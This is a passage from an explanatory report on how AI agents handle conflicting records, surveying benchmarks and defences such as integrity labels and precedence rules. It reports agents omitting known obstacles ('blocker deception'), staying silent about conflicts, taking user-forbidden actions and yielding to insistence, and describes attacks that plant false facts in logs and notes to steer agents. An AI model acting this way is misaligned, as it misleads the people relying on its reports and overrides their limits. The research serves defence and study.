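The paper reverses the first two columns and concludes that models are better at catching false messages than at accepting genuine ones, but its overall accuracy figures contradict this. GPT-OSS's overall accuracy of 85.6% is possible only if about 62% of the messages belong to the group on which it scored 89.1%, and 62% of the dataset's messages are genuine. The same calculation works for the other five models. So on average, the models missed about 36% of the false messages and wrongly rejected 14% of the genuine ones.

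GPT-OSS had the highest accuracy, although DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 are many times larger. It also wrote about twice as much per answer as any other model, so longer reasoning may have made up for its smaller size. Larger models in CodeCrash usually resisted false text better than smaller ones from the same family, so size alone isn't a disadvantage.

False statements about a change's purpose were harder to detect than wrong file paths or operations. The changed code shows which file a programmer edited, but often not why.

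### Hints and column descriptions in databases

Databases have their own documentation, such as column descriptions. A model may rely on it when translating a plain-language question into SQL, the standard database language. BIRD, a leading test of this skill, supplies most questions with a human-written hint. One hint defines a school's "eligible free rate" as the number of free meals divided by enrolment.

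*SEED* (2025) reviewed all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set and found that 148 (9.65%) had no hint and 105 (6.84%) had a wrong one. The errors included faulty calculations, wrong columns, and values that didn't match the database. In one example from *SALUS* (2026), the question is about the racing driver Michael Schumacher, but the hint names another driver, Alex Yoong.

In the sample that SALUS examined, 134 errors were in the SQL queries that the benchmark counts as correct, and only three were in the hints. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found errors in 52.8% of a smaller version of BIRD. One error was a column description that read "unuseful", although the data show that the column is useful.

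Wrong documentation can produce an error that looks like a normal result. Suppose a company's documentation lists the status of active customers as "A", but the column contains "active". A query for "A" returns no customers, and the agent may report that the company has no active ones. It could avoid this by first listing the values in the column. But if the column contains only the numbers 1 and 2, the agent needs the documentation to know which one means active.

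*DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such checks before it writes its own hints. It divides the question into parts, guesses which column and value each part refers to, and tests every guess by querying the database. It can discover that "state special school" appears in the data as "SSS", which a search for similar wording would probably miss. The system improved the accuracy of existing models by up to 10.8% when they had no human hints.

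The same study shows how heavily models can depend on the human hints. Many of BIRD's hints contain pieces of the correct query. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with them scored 57.2% with the original hints and 41.7% after the leaked answers were removed. A version trained without hints scored 45.0% in the second test. DIVER replaces the human hints, so its results don't show how often it would notice that one of them was wrong. *MCI-SQL* (2026) provides a corrected version of BIRD that could help measure this, because it deliberately keeps noisy and misleading hints.

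### Logs and incident write-ups

After a failure, an agent may have to compare the log a program wrote as it ran with an account engineers wrote afterwards. The log is usually better for the order of events, and the account for the reasons behind them. If the log puts the start of an outage at 13:52 and the account puts it at 14:05, both may be right, because the engineers may have counted from the first complaint rather than the first failed request. A difference of a whole number of hours may only mean that the two use different time zones.

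Log messages can also be false even if no attacker has changed them. A programmer writes the text of each message in advance, as with the print statements in CodeCrash. If the payment program logs "payment completed" before the bank responds, that message will be in the log even when the program times out after 30 seconds and the payment fails. The agent would have to check the bank's records to find out whether the payment went through.

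## Acting on one source without telling the user

When an agent acts on a disputed record, it creates new records that usually don't mention the dispute. Suppose a database lists a customer as "active", a note from 5 March records a cancellation, and the agent reads both and decides to trust the database. It then makes a *tool call*, a structured instruction to another program, such as `send_invoice(customer=4471, amount=60)`. The call has fields for the customer and the amount, but none for the conflicting note. The billing system stores the invoice and the agent reports that it has finished. Anyone who opens the account later sees an active customer with a recent invoice.

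*Silent resolution* means choosing one of two conflicting values and going ahead without mentioning the conflict. *Disclosure* means telling the user that the sources conflict, whether or not the agent then picks one. If the database field is right in 90% of conflicts, an agent that silently follows it will usually be right, but the user won't know which records to check.

An agent that writes a value back to the database can also mislead the next agent. Suppose it believes the note and changes the status field to "cancelled". In the earlier calculation, the original field and the note together gave a 49% probability that the customer had cancelled. The next agent to open the account finds two records that agree. With the same invented rates, and only two possible statuses, the field shows "cancelled" for 70% of customers who have cancelled and for 1% of the others. That agent would multiply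 the odds by 70 for the field and by 60 for the note, and get a probability of 99.5%. The probability is still 49%, because the new field value is only a copy of the note.

Updating the field to match the note removed the disagreement, which was the best reason anyone had to phone the customer. Evidence of the disagreement would survive if the database kept old values or recorded the note as the field's source. But the next agent would still have to look for that evidence, and it would have little reason to because the two records now match.

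### Customers whose names don't match

*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice a conflict before they act on it. The study tested nine models on 238 tasks. In each task, the agent talked with a simulated user and could use tools to look things up or make changes. Every task contained one conflict, and the agent's instructions contained no warning about it.

In the 93 retail tasks, the agent worked for a shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders in its database. The simulated user gave a customer's email address and a name that did not match it. For example, a user might call himself Jack Lee but give Maria Sim's email address. The agent's instructions required the email, name and postcode to match before it revealed personal details or changed an order.

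The 74 contact tasks were closer to a conflict between two stored records. The agent had a contact list and a history of changes to it, which together contained an expired entry and a current one for the same person. The user asked for the expired one. In the other 71 tasks, the user made a false claim about the world, such as that sushi comes from Korea, and asked for something that depended on it, such as an import tariff.

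An agent succeeded only if it explicitly identified the conflict and never revealed or changed protected information. A language model judged each conversation against a description of the expected outcome, and human annotators checked the judgments. The table gives the human-verified success rates.

| Model | Mismatched names | Outdated contacts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 57% | 45% |
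| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65% | 70% | 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62% | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51% | 62% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 80% | 7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46% | 34% | 38% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 38% | 67% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19% | 38% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 23% | 8% |

The nine models averaged 46% on the mismatched names and 55% on the outdated contacts. The result for names is especially poor because the instructions described the check that the agents failed to make. Skill at one kind of conflict didn't carry over to the others. MiniMax-M3 was the best model at correcting false facts but the third worst at catching a false name. Each model tried each task only once, so gaps of about ten points between models could be due to chance.

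The scores don't show how many of the failures were silent. An agent failed if it gave Maria Sim's address to a stranger without noticing the mismatch, but it also failed if it refused the request for an unrelated reason and never mentioned the name. Lyu and colleagues don't report these outcomes separately. The scores also don't measure false alarms. Every task contained a conflict, so an agent that challenged every caller would score very well even though it would do badly in a real shop.

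According to Lyu and colleagues, the agents caught the mismatch about equally often whether the user made one simple request or three complicated ones, and whether the false name resembled the email address or looked nothing like it. If so, the models probably weren't comparing the name with the record at all, since a close resemblance didn't make the mismatch harder to catch. The paper gives no figures for either comparison.

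The retail tasks are also an exception to the idea that an agent should report both conflicting values. The user may be an impostor, and the customer's name is one of the details the agent has to protect. If the agent said "The name on this account is Maria Sim," it would disclose the conflict but also leak the name. The agent should tell the user that the details don't match, without revealing what the database contains. It doesn't have to decide that the database is right. The user may have changed their name last month, but the agent should still withhold the address until it has better evidence.

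Some agents noticed that a contact was outdated and used it anyway. In one task, the database listed a working phone number and another marked "Not in Use". GPT-5.1 correctly inferred that the second number had expired, but used it after the simulated user kept insisting. Lyu and colleagues call this *temporal sycophancy*. The user offered no new information, so repetition alone seems to have changed the model's choice. A user's insistence can still be good evidence in other cases, since people often know things about their contacts that aren't in a database.

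### Stored preferences against written procedures

Pandey measured which of two sources agents follow and whether they mention the other. One was the agent's stored memory, which is text saved about a user from earlier conversations. The other was a *skill file*, in which a developer describes how to do a task. Both are text, so the results can't show whether an agent would prefer a database field to a support note. They are more useful as evidence about order, explicit rules and agents' silence about the source they didn't follow.

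The 52 scenarios comprised 13 of each of four types:

- **Facts:** the two sources give different server addresses.
- **Format:** the user likes one-sentence confirmations, but the skill file requires a report of at least 300 words.
- **Procedure:** the user clears a cache with one command, and the skill file prescribes another.
- **Permission:** the user has forbidden an action, such as changing a database without approval, that the skill file requires.

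Each of three open-weight models ran every scenario three times under each of three conditions, and 1,383 of the 1,404 planned runs finished. In the basic condition, the memory came after the skill file, which put it closer to the task. The second condition reversed the order. The third kept the basic order but added a rule that the skill file "MUST take absolute and total precedence" in any conflict. A program identified which source the model had followed from the tool call or the form of the answer, and excluded runs it couldn't classify.

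The table shows how often each model followed the skill file.

| Model | Conflict | Memory last | Skill file last | Memory last, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 52% | 69% | 41% |
| | Format | 39% | 21% | 65% |
| | Procedure | 48% | 76% | 36% |
| | Permission | 77% | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Facts | 81% | 90% | 87% |
| | Format | 32% | 15% | 83% |
| | Procedure | 84% | 91% | 92% |
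| | Permission | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Facts | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| | Format | 87% | 87% | 97% |
| | Procedure | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| | Permission | 28% | 23% | 90% |

Neither source had a general advantage. Without the rule, Llama 3.3 70B followed the developer on what to do and the user on how to present it. GPT-OSS followed the developer on everything except permissions, where it usually respected the user's prohibition.

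Moving the skill file nearer the task made all three models more likely to follow it on facts and procedures. Pandey calculates that six results would all move in the same direction by chance only about 3% of the time. But across all 12 results, seven moved towards the later source, three moved away and two didn't change, which could easily be chance. An effect on facts and procedures is still plausible, because the later source also had more influence in the Oxford experiments with numbers and summaries, but the reversal for format is unexplained.

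These percentages are rough. Each is based on at most 39 runs, which are three repeats of 13 scenarios that one person wrote, so they provide less evidence than 39 independent cases would.

### What an explicit rule changed

The rule worked well for the two larger models, though less well than the paper's abstract suggests. Their remaining non-compliance is 3–10% in the abstract but 0–17% in the full results. Llama 3.3 70B broke the rule in 13% of conflicts about facts and 17% of conflicts about format, while GPT-OSS never broke it in conflicts about facts or procedures.

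Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, broke the rule to obey the skill file in 59% of conflicts about facts and 64% of conflicts about procedures, which were the conflicts where the rule mattered most. Both results were slightly worse than without the rule, although the differences could be due to chance. Moving the skill file to the end helped this model more than the rule did. On procedures, it followed the file 76% of the time after the move and 36% of the time with the rule. Pandey did not test the two changes together.

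The most worrying change was in GPT-OSS's handling of permissions. In these scenarios, the user's memory prohibited an action that the skill file required, such as deleting accounts or emailing clients outside certain hours. GPT-OSS took the prohibited action in 11 of 39 runs without the rule and 35 of 39 with it. The rule didn't mention permissions or irreversible actions, and a developer could easily add a rule like it just to settle which server address to use.

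In GPT-OSS's defence, it was following a rule that called for absolute precedence. Pandey accepts that the measurement alone can't show whether this is an improvement, but regards it as a warning, because a company can carry out a postponed action later but often can't undo one it has taken. The cost calculation for closing an account supports this view, since a mistaken closure cost five times as much as a mistaken delay. Llama 3.3 70B is also a concern because it took the forbidden action in 97% of runs even without the rule.

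A company might instruct its AI agent that the billing database always overrides support notes, because some cancellation notes are outdated. But employees also use notes to record things that no database field has room for, such as "don't close this account until the dispute is settled". An agent that applied the instruction literally would ignore that note along with the outdated ones.

### Whether the agents could have explained

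Pandey reports that models wrote no text in 876 of the 887 runs in which they called a tool, or 98.8%. This mostly shows that these models don't write text alongside a tool call, and it is weaker evidence of concealment than it appears. Pandey describes the test as single-shot and treats the tool call as the agent's whole output, so the agents apparently had no later turn in which to explain. In ordinary use, an agent gets the tool's result back and then writes a closing message, where it could report that it had used the new server although the user's saved preference was the old one.

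The 506 runs in which the model wrote text are more informative. In 354 of them (70%), it wrote nothing about the conflict. In another 70, it acted on one source but mentioned the conflict or justified its choice, and in 82 it stopped and asked the user. Models therefore disclosed the conflict in 30% of these runs and in 11% of all runs. The remaining 89% is the figure for silence given earlier, which may be slightly too high because the program that classified the answers by their wording could have missed an unusual phrasing.

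GPT-OSS produced 79 of the 82 runs that ended in a question. Adding the precedence rule cut these from 31 to 11, so the rule made the model more obedient but less likely to ask. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, disclosed the conflict more often with the rule, in 22 of 54 answers compared with 15 of 60 without it.

Two of Llama's disclosures show how disclosure can be useful. When the skill file required JSON, a format that other programs can read, Llama produced the JSON, then noted that the user preferred plain language and added a short plain-language version. A person reading this would learn about both requirements, but a program expecting only JSON might fail on the extra sentences. An agent that reports to software therefore needs somewhere else to put its explanation.

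Tests suggest that agents don't reliably disclose a conflict even when they write a closing message. In Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated instruction files, Claude Code nearly always pointed out the conflict, while Codex CLI almost never did until the user's instructions asked for a list of inconsistencies. Yet the Claude agents in Mehtiyev and colleagues' study seldom mentioned the outdated paths they had used. Disclosure rates vary too much to summarise with a single number for all AI agents, because they depend on the model, the software around it and the instructions.

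### Problems that agents leave out of their reports

A source conflict is one of many things an agent might need to mention. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman measured how often agents mention problems in data they prepare for analysis. In one example, each row of a file has a date and a list of all the companies in the S&P 500 share index on that date. An agent that expected one company per row might keep only the first name on each list. The resulting table would look normal but track a single company instead of the index.

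The researchers scored the data and the warnings separately. An agent could produce correct figures and still lose marks for omitting something the reader needed to know, such as missing coverage or a change of units. A program looked for the warnings by matching keywords in the agent's written answer.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 74% of the relevant problems on average. The researchers then ran it in a four-step cycle in which it planned the task, carried it out, checked the answer, and either tried again or referred the matter to a person. The rate rose to 90%, above the 85% that the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved without the cycle. When the task contained no hint about the problem, the cycle raised Haiku's rate from 57% to 74%.

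Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that agents stay silent about problems largely because their procedure doesn't require them to report any. That fits the Codex CLI result, where asking for inconsistencies was enough to get them reported. However, the planning step may also have helped Haiku notice the problems, and the scores don't distinguish noticing from reporting. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained nothing from the procedure.

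Only one of the ten groups of tasks involved an undeclared disagreement between sources, so the 74% and 90% are not disclosure rates for source conflicts. In that group, the agent had to combine World Bank statistics with those of Gapminder, another collection of development data. Another type of problem, in which a dataset's documentation did not match the format of the data, is closer to a contradiction between a field and a note. Sonnet failed to mention this mismatch in 18 of 19 cases and Haiku in all 18 of its cases, although both almost always mentioned units that needed converting. Many runs supplied only the raw data files, so the agents may not have had the documentation to compare.

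Newer models do not always report more than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this kind of omission, which OpenAI calls "blocker deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the overview's finding that both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

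An obstacle may not involve a source conflict. An agent that can't open the support notes, for instance, has nothing to compare the status field with. But the word "known" rules out the innocent explanation that the models never came across the problem. If an agent checks the field, fails to open the notes and reports only that the account is active, its user will assume it checked everything.

### Correct summaries and uncorrected records

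An agent can also create a conflict between a field and a note. *When AI Fixes the Summary but Leaves the System Wrong*, by the digital consultancy Mostly Serious, describes a small test of this. GPT-5.4, running in Codex, worked inside a simulated company with support tickets, internal messages, billing records and work orders. The testers gave it early information, then more accurate information, and checked whether it had corrected the company's records.

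In 32 of the 36 runs, at least one record was still wrong at the end. In 28 of those, the error concerned billing conditions or reviews of account credit. The agent had often understood the new information and written an accurate summary, but it hadn't changed every field that depended on that information.

An employee who reads the summary will think the matter is settled, but a program that reads the billing field will act on the old value. The next agent to read both will find that they contradict each other. If it follows a rule to always trust the database, it may replace the correct summary with the outdated value.

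The 89% failure rate may make the agent's work on individual fields look worse than it was, because a single wrong field made the whole run a failure. If a hypothetical run had ten fields to correct and the agent got each one right 80% of the time, independently, it would leave no errors in only 11% of runs, which matches the observed four successes in 36. Even so, one wrong billing field is enough to make a company send a wrong invoice.

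The testers then added a general instruction to check and fix the affected fields whenever new information arrived. All nine runs without the instruction failed, as did seven of the nine with it. A difference of two runs could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't show whether the instruction helped.

Mostly Serious ran this test itself, on two scenarios with one model, and it has a commercial reason to publish such a result because it sells help with designing AI workflows. The test is still useful because the testers checked the fields rather than the agent's account of its work. An evaluation that graded only the summaries would have missed most of the errors.

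### Errors in real deployments

It is hard to find well-documented cases in which a deployed agent read two conflicting records, chose the wrong one and acted without mentioning the conflict. Most published accounts of agents giving customers false information involve other kinds of failure.

The closest example is *Confident, Fluent, and Wrong*, an anonymous blog post about an agent its writer built to answer a support team's questions about customer accounts. The agent told an employee that a customer's subscription had been cancelled, and the employee told the customer that the service would end that month. But the cancellation request was still in a queue. The agent had read a table that a program updated only every few hours.

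The post doesn't explain how a lagging table could show a cancellation that nobody had processed yet. Perhaps the table recorded requests instead of completed cancellations, in which case "cancelled" had two meanings, as "active" does in Paddle's and Square's systems. Either way, the agent read only one source, so it never saw a conflict to resolve.

The team responded by adding the time of the last update to each record the agent receives. The agent now has to mention that time when it answers questions about subscriptions or payments, and if billing data is more than 15 minutes old, it has to warn the employee instead of stating the status as a fact. These disclosures wouldn't reveal a contradictory note, but they give the employee a reason to check before promising the customer anything.

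The post also cites research in which Atlan, a company that sells data-management software, traced most of the agent failures it examined to the data rather than the model. That category is much broader than source conflicts and would include a single outdated table, as in the blogger's own case.

Inventing information is a different error from trusting the wrong record. SearchUnify's *Why Your AI Agent Sounds Confident But Gets Things Wrong* describes how users of the code editor Cursor were logged out when they switched devices. A support bot called "Sam" told one of them that the cause was a new policy limiting each subscription to one device. No such policy existed, and some users cancelled their subscriptions as the story spread. No record contained the false claim, so better rules for weighing conflicting records would not have prevented the error.

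Tool failures are also a separate problem. In Chen and Arifuzzaman's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting in 22 of 147 runs, and the receiving program rejected it. The agent may still have read and weighed its sources well. In the Horizon case, people rather than an AI agent chose to trust a computer's figures over the sub-postmasters' accounts.

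Few cases have been documented, but that is weak evidence that they are rare. A fabricated policy is easy to expose because anyone can ask the company whether it exists. When a customer who has cancelled receives an invoice, the company will probably find "active" in the status field, correct it and blame outdated data. Someone would need a log of what the agent read before sending the invoice to discover that it had also read the cancellation note and ignored it.

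## False entries written by an attacker

Some false records are deliberate. A customer who wants to avoid an invoice might falsely claim to have cancelled on 5 March, using a web form that the company's software saves as a support note. A rival company might send cancellation messages in other people's names. Knowing how often employees make honest mistakes is little help in judging whether notes like these are true.

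In the earlier calculation, a cancellation note existed for 60% of the customers who had cancelled and 1% of the others, so it multiplied the odds of cancellation by 60. Suppose someone plants false notes on the accounts of another 2% of the customers who haven't cancelled. The likelihood ratio falls to 60/3, or 20, and the probability of cancellation, given an "active" field and a note, falls from 49% to 24%. But the attacker can later plant more notes, or pick the accounts where false notes do the most damage, so the rate the company measured may be wrong. If an attacker is certain to write a cancellation note on a particular account, the note will exist whether or not the customer has cancelled, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

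The agent therefore needs to know who can write to each source, and the format doesn't show this. A note that only logged-in employees can write is harder to falsify than a database field that copies its value from a public web form. An attacker who can write freely can also enter the same claim twice. In tests by Schuster and colleagues, this repetition was enough to make every model switch from a government source's claim to the repeated one.

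### What an attacker can put in a field or a note

A typed field limits what an attacker can write. If an account's status can only be "active" or "cancelled", an attacker who controls the field can make it false but can't add anything else. In a free-text note, an attacker can also include text that a language model mistakes for an instruction, an attack called *prompt injection*. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) studies this threat in medicine, where an attacker could add text to a patient's record to change an AI system's answer.

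Many fields contain free text, however. For example, a username has a fixed place in a log, but its text was chosen by a stranger. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that when a cloud provider accurately logs the names of stored files, any model that reads the log also reads outsiders' text. Restricting a field to numbers keeps out commands but not false values. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a compromised device can report false counters as well as false log entries. The paper proposes checking that different kinds of measurement agree within a set tolerance, but warns that related sensors can agree and still be wrong.

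### False statements work better than commands

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested agents that diagnose faults in computer systems by reading logs and similar records. Without any special access, the researchers got false explanations of a fault into those records. Each came with a harmful "repair", such as returning to a version of a program with a known security hole. Two kinds of agent, running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, looked after a simulated social network, shop and hotel booking service, and adopted the harmful repair in about 90% of 180 trials.

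The researchers tried ten ordinary prompt injections on the combination of agent and system that was easiest to deceive, and none worked. In about half of those runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found a similar contrast when GPT-4o-mini read security logs. Direct commands were ineffective, but misleading context often worked, and summarising was the most vulnerable task.

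GPT-4.1 was deceived somewhat less often than GPT-4o (84% against 96%), and both models are now old. The agents also added true details to the false diagnoses, such as the exact version of the server software. An engineer who checked those details might then trust the rest of the diagnosis.

These agents had no authoritative record to check the false explanation against. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) includes such a record in each of its 90 cases, which involve office work, software projects and a marketplace. In one case, a buyer claims a refund of $1,074.99 in a statement, but the order record allows $899.99, and the user tells the agent to follow the order record.

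The researchers count planted text, whether a command or a claim, as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its author has no authority over. A false claim about the refund amount is therefore an attack. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false answer would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that.

Across 1,433 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 17.0%, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. Naming the authoritative record may partly explain why this is far below 90%, but the two studies also used different models and tasks. The table shows the results for different kinds of planted text, with and without a language-model filter that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it.

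| Planted text | Success without a defence | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Command to produce a certain outcome | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| False rule for deciding | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| False limit on the possible actions | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| False warning about consequences | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| False explanation of what a value means | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| False statement of the current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |

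Without a defence, only false rules clearly succeeded more often than commands, and the other differences could be due to chance. With the filter, false statements of fact succeeded about five times as often as commands. In the two models the researchers examined closely, the filter completely removed about four in five commands but only about three in ten of the false facts and explanations. A false order total is hard to filter out because it looks like what an order record normally contains.

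In one marketplace case, a buyer complained that a camera was faulty. A plain command to refuse the refund failed on all five models, but an invented report from a service centre worked on three. The report described a test supposedly done after the complaint but was dated two days before it. An agent that compared the dates would have had good reason to doubt the report.

Agents that resisted the planted text often didn't mention it in their reasoning. GLM-5 neither followed nor mentioned it in 61.5% of the runs the researchers examined, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43.4%. Repeating the user's request after every record reduced the share of runs in which Sonnet followed the text from 12.0% to 5.4%, but raised the share in which it ignored the text without mentioning it to 71.0%. In those runs the buyer doesn't get the extra money, but the company may never learn that the buyer tried.

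*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested attacks on product and compliance documents, also found that falsifying values was the most effective attack. These attempts succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, compared with 65.1% for all attacks.

### How integrity labels work

A false statement can look like any other, so some systems ignore the wording and track who could have written it. An *integrity label* marks how far a system should trust a piece of data. *SPA* (2026) traces the idea to Biba's classical security model, in which low-integrity data must not influence actions that require higher-integrity data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies such labels to AI agents in three steps.

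1. Software tags each value according to who could have written it. The simplest tags are "trusted" (T) and "untrusted" (U), but a tag can also list every possible writer.
2. A result inherits the lowest tag among its inputs, so combining T with U gives U. If the tags list writers, the result gets everyone on any of the lists. Everything in the model's context counts as an input, because it is hard to tell which parts affected the answer.
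3. Before the agent takes a sensitive action, a program outside the model checks the tags and blocks the action if it depends on untrusted data.

The program in the third step doesn't read the note, so a persuasive note has no more effect on it than a clumsy one.

Suppose that only the billing software can write the customer's status field, and that the cancellation note came from a public web form. The field gets the tag T and the note gets U. Once the agent has read both, its context is untrusted, so the program stops it from closing the account. The labels prevent an attacker from causing a sensitive action, but they can also make it easy to block one. If the company classes sending an invoice as sensitive, a customer could avoid invoices by leaving any note, even one asking about opening hours.

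FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the agent that makes decisions, which receives only a placeholder for the note. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the note and answers a question in a fixed form, such as yes or no to "Does this note report a cancellation?" The company can then use a "yes" to put an invoice on hold but not to close an account.

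A command in the note can't reach the main agent this way, because the agent receives only a yes or no. But a false report of a cancellation still produces a "yes", which is enough for a dishonest customer to delay an invoice.

Labels also help when an agent changes a field to match a note. In the earlier example, the next agent found two matching records and wrongly put the probability of cancellation at 99.5%. With labeling, the field's new value gets the same label as the note, so it remains untrusted. The software can get the information it needs to assign labels from a provenance record, if the company keeps one.

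A trusted value can still be wrong, because a field keeps its trusted tag even when a failed update has left it out of date. The tags limit what an attacker can make the agent do, but they don't show whether the customer cancelled.

### Protection and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 everyday tasks for agents. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With them, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, but both completed fewer tasks in most settings. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

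| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some tasks failed because the model had difficulty with placeholders. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The labels are designed to block other tasks, such as the many banking tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The tested version left out the fixed-form answers, so these results don't show how well those answers work.

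The absence of successful attacks is less reassuring for false records than for commands, because the researchers did not count attacks that changed only the text an agent passed on, without changing its actions or leaking secrets. For example, they would not have counted an attack that only put a false cancellation date into a summary.

Zhang and colleagues adapted CaMeL, another system that tracks where values come from, to their own cases. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time, down from 17.0%, but the agent completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 95.3%. An undefended agent that randomly refused enough tasks to complete only 13.3% would let through about 2.4% of attacks, so much of the protection may have come from completing fewer tasks. The original CaMeL might perform better. With the filter, 6.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 98.0% of ordinary tasks.

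Pasquini and colleagues tested a simpler defence for computer logs. They replaced any text that outsiders could have written with a neutral name, such as "User#12", before the agent read the log. All of their attacks then failed, and the agents diagnosed real faults about as well as before. This works because an engineer rarely needs to know what a stranger typed to find a fault in a server. In a support note, however, the customer's own words are the evidence, so hiding them would remove the report of a cancellation along with any attack.

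### Honest notes from untrusted writers

Suppose a customer emails to cancel and an employee forgets to enter the cancellation. The email is untrusted, but it is correct and may be the only evidence that the field is wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the more general objection that agents may have good reason to follow outside documents, and cautious rules can stop them. Low tags also spread, because every result inherits them, until the tags no longer distinguish much. The paper suggests that authenticated sources could justify looser restrictions. For instance, a company could give a cancellation request from a logged-in customer a higher tag than one from a public form.

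The usual response is to send blocked cases to a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this. The person can approve each action separately, or *endorse* the untrusted text once, which changes its tag to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the person has to give ten approvals or one endorsement. The paper's agent takes the tags into account when it plans. On AgentDojo, it needed human help up to 1.9 times less often than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any help.

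Those figures measure only workload. The researchers ran the tests without attacks and assumed that the person would approve every request, so the tests didn't measure whether people can spot a false note. Costa and colleagues warn that people who have to confirm too many actions get tired of checking them.

An attacker can add to that workload. In the earlier example, 3,681 customers had both an active field and a cancellation note. The planted notes raise this number to 7,443, and the cost of phoning them all rises from 7,362 to 14,886. Calling is still cheaper than holding every invoice, which would cost 28,215, but the staff have to make about twice as many calls.

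The employee who calls should use the phone number in the customer's account, because whoever wrote a false note could also have put a false number in it. After the call, it is safer for the employee to enter the confirmed status in the database and leave the note untrusted. Even if the customer really cancelled, the note could also contain a command, and endorsing the whole note would make that command trusted too.

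## Precedence rules, prompts and system designs

A company that expects its records to conflict can decide in advance which source should take precedence. Businesses did this long before AI agents, because a company with several databases often has several records for the same customer. *Master data management* software merges these into one record, using *survivorship rules* to determine which value to keep when the records differ. Oracle's *Survivorship Rules* describes ready-made rules that pick the newest value, the oldest value or the value from the most trusted source.

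Fixed precedence rules are predictable and take little work to apply, and staff can easily check whether the software followed them. But they ignore most of the evidence about a particular conflict, and ordinary events can make them choose the wrong source.

### Three fixed rules

Always trusting the field fails when a customer cancels by phone and the employee writes a note but never changes the status. Ranking the possible values can cause a similar problem. IBM's instructions for its master data software suggest ranking a credit card's status as "Active > Hold > Inactive". If either of two systems lists the card as active, the merged record will too, even if that system is wrong. The same ranking for subscriptions would hide every cancellation that had reached only one of the two systems.

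A rule that prefers the newest value fails when the date records the wrong event. According to Stibo Systems' *Survivorship Value Rules*, the company's software by default uses the time when a value was imported into it. A two-year-old "active" status imported this morning would therefore override a cancellation imported last week. The software can instead use the date of the last edit in the original system, which is better, but correcting a customer's postcode may update that date without anyone checking the status.

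A rule that prefers the system of record can fail when that system has no value. Under the trusted-source rule in Stibo Systems' *Configuring Survivorship Rules*, deleting a value from the trusted source doesn't delete it from the merged record, and a value from a less trusted source doesn't replace it. Suppose a customer changes phone number, and an employee deletes the old number from the billing system, which is the trusted source, while the new number is only in the support system. The merged record keeps the old number, which neither system now contains, and an agent that uses it may call a stranger.

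A merged record can also hide a conflict. If IBM's rules end in a tie, the software takes the value from the record with the lowest number, which is usually the oldest, and the result looks like any other value. IBM keeps the original records and can list the systems they came from, so an agent should read the originals as well as the merged record.

### Rules for each field

One source is rarely best for everything. Oracle's *How Source System Confidence Levels Work With Survivorship Rules* explains how a company can set its trust in a source separately for each kind of fact. A company might trust its finance system over its marketing system for customers' addresses, and its human resources system for employees' names. IBM similarly lets a rule for one field override the general rule. Workday keeps the most recently updated home email address when two records differ, according to *Reference*,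 its page on merging contact details.

Cancer registries apply the same idea to forms and free text. If a pathology report contains several tumour sizes, KCR's *Tumor Size Summary* tells staff to use the one from the structured checklist. If there is only text, they use the final diagnosis first, then the microscopic examination, then the examination by eye. The *Solid Tumor Rules* of Dickie, Johnson and colleagues (2024) set a separate order of documents for identifying a tumour's cell type.

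Separate rules for different kinds of data can be much more accurate than a single rule. Suppose half of a company's conflicts are about payments, where the field is right 95% of the time, and half are about contact details, where the field is right 30% of the time and the note 70%. Always following the field would be right in 62.5% of conflicts. Following the field for payments and the note for contact details would be right in 82.5%.

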